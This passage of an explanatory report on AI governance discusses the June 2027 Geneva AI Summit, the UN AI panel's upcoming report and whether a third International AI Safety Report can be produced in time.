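The next obvious deadline is the Geneva AI Summit. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced at New Delhi that his country would host it, and the United Arab Emirates will host the next one in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The Swiss communications office, BAKOM, has since set the dates for 21 and 22 June 2027 in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Safe use of AI is one of the summit's priorities, and the Swiss government has chosen Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the research centre CERN until 2025, to shape its scientific side. A scientific report ought to be welcome there, but BAKOM does not mention the International AI Safety Report.

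The UN panel's next annual report may come out before a third edition of the International AI Safety Report. Mila reports that the panel's report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. If Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also chaired the third edition, he would have to finish two large reports on AI within weeks of each other, and some ministers would probably read only one.

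Time is also getting short. The 2026 edition took twelve months from the first planning to publication, so a team working at that pace would have had to start by about June 2026 to be ready for Geneva. There is little public sign that one did. About six months remain, roughly what Bengio's team had for the much smaller interim edition. The work might go faster this time because the writers could revise the existing text, but they would still need a contract, a Chair and a Panel that has been told about the review.
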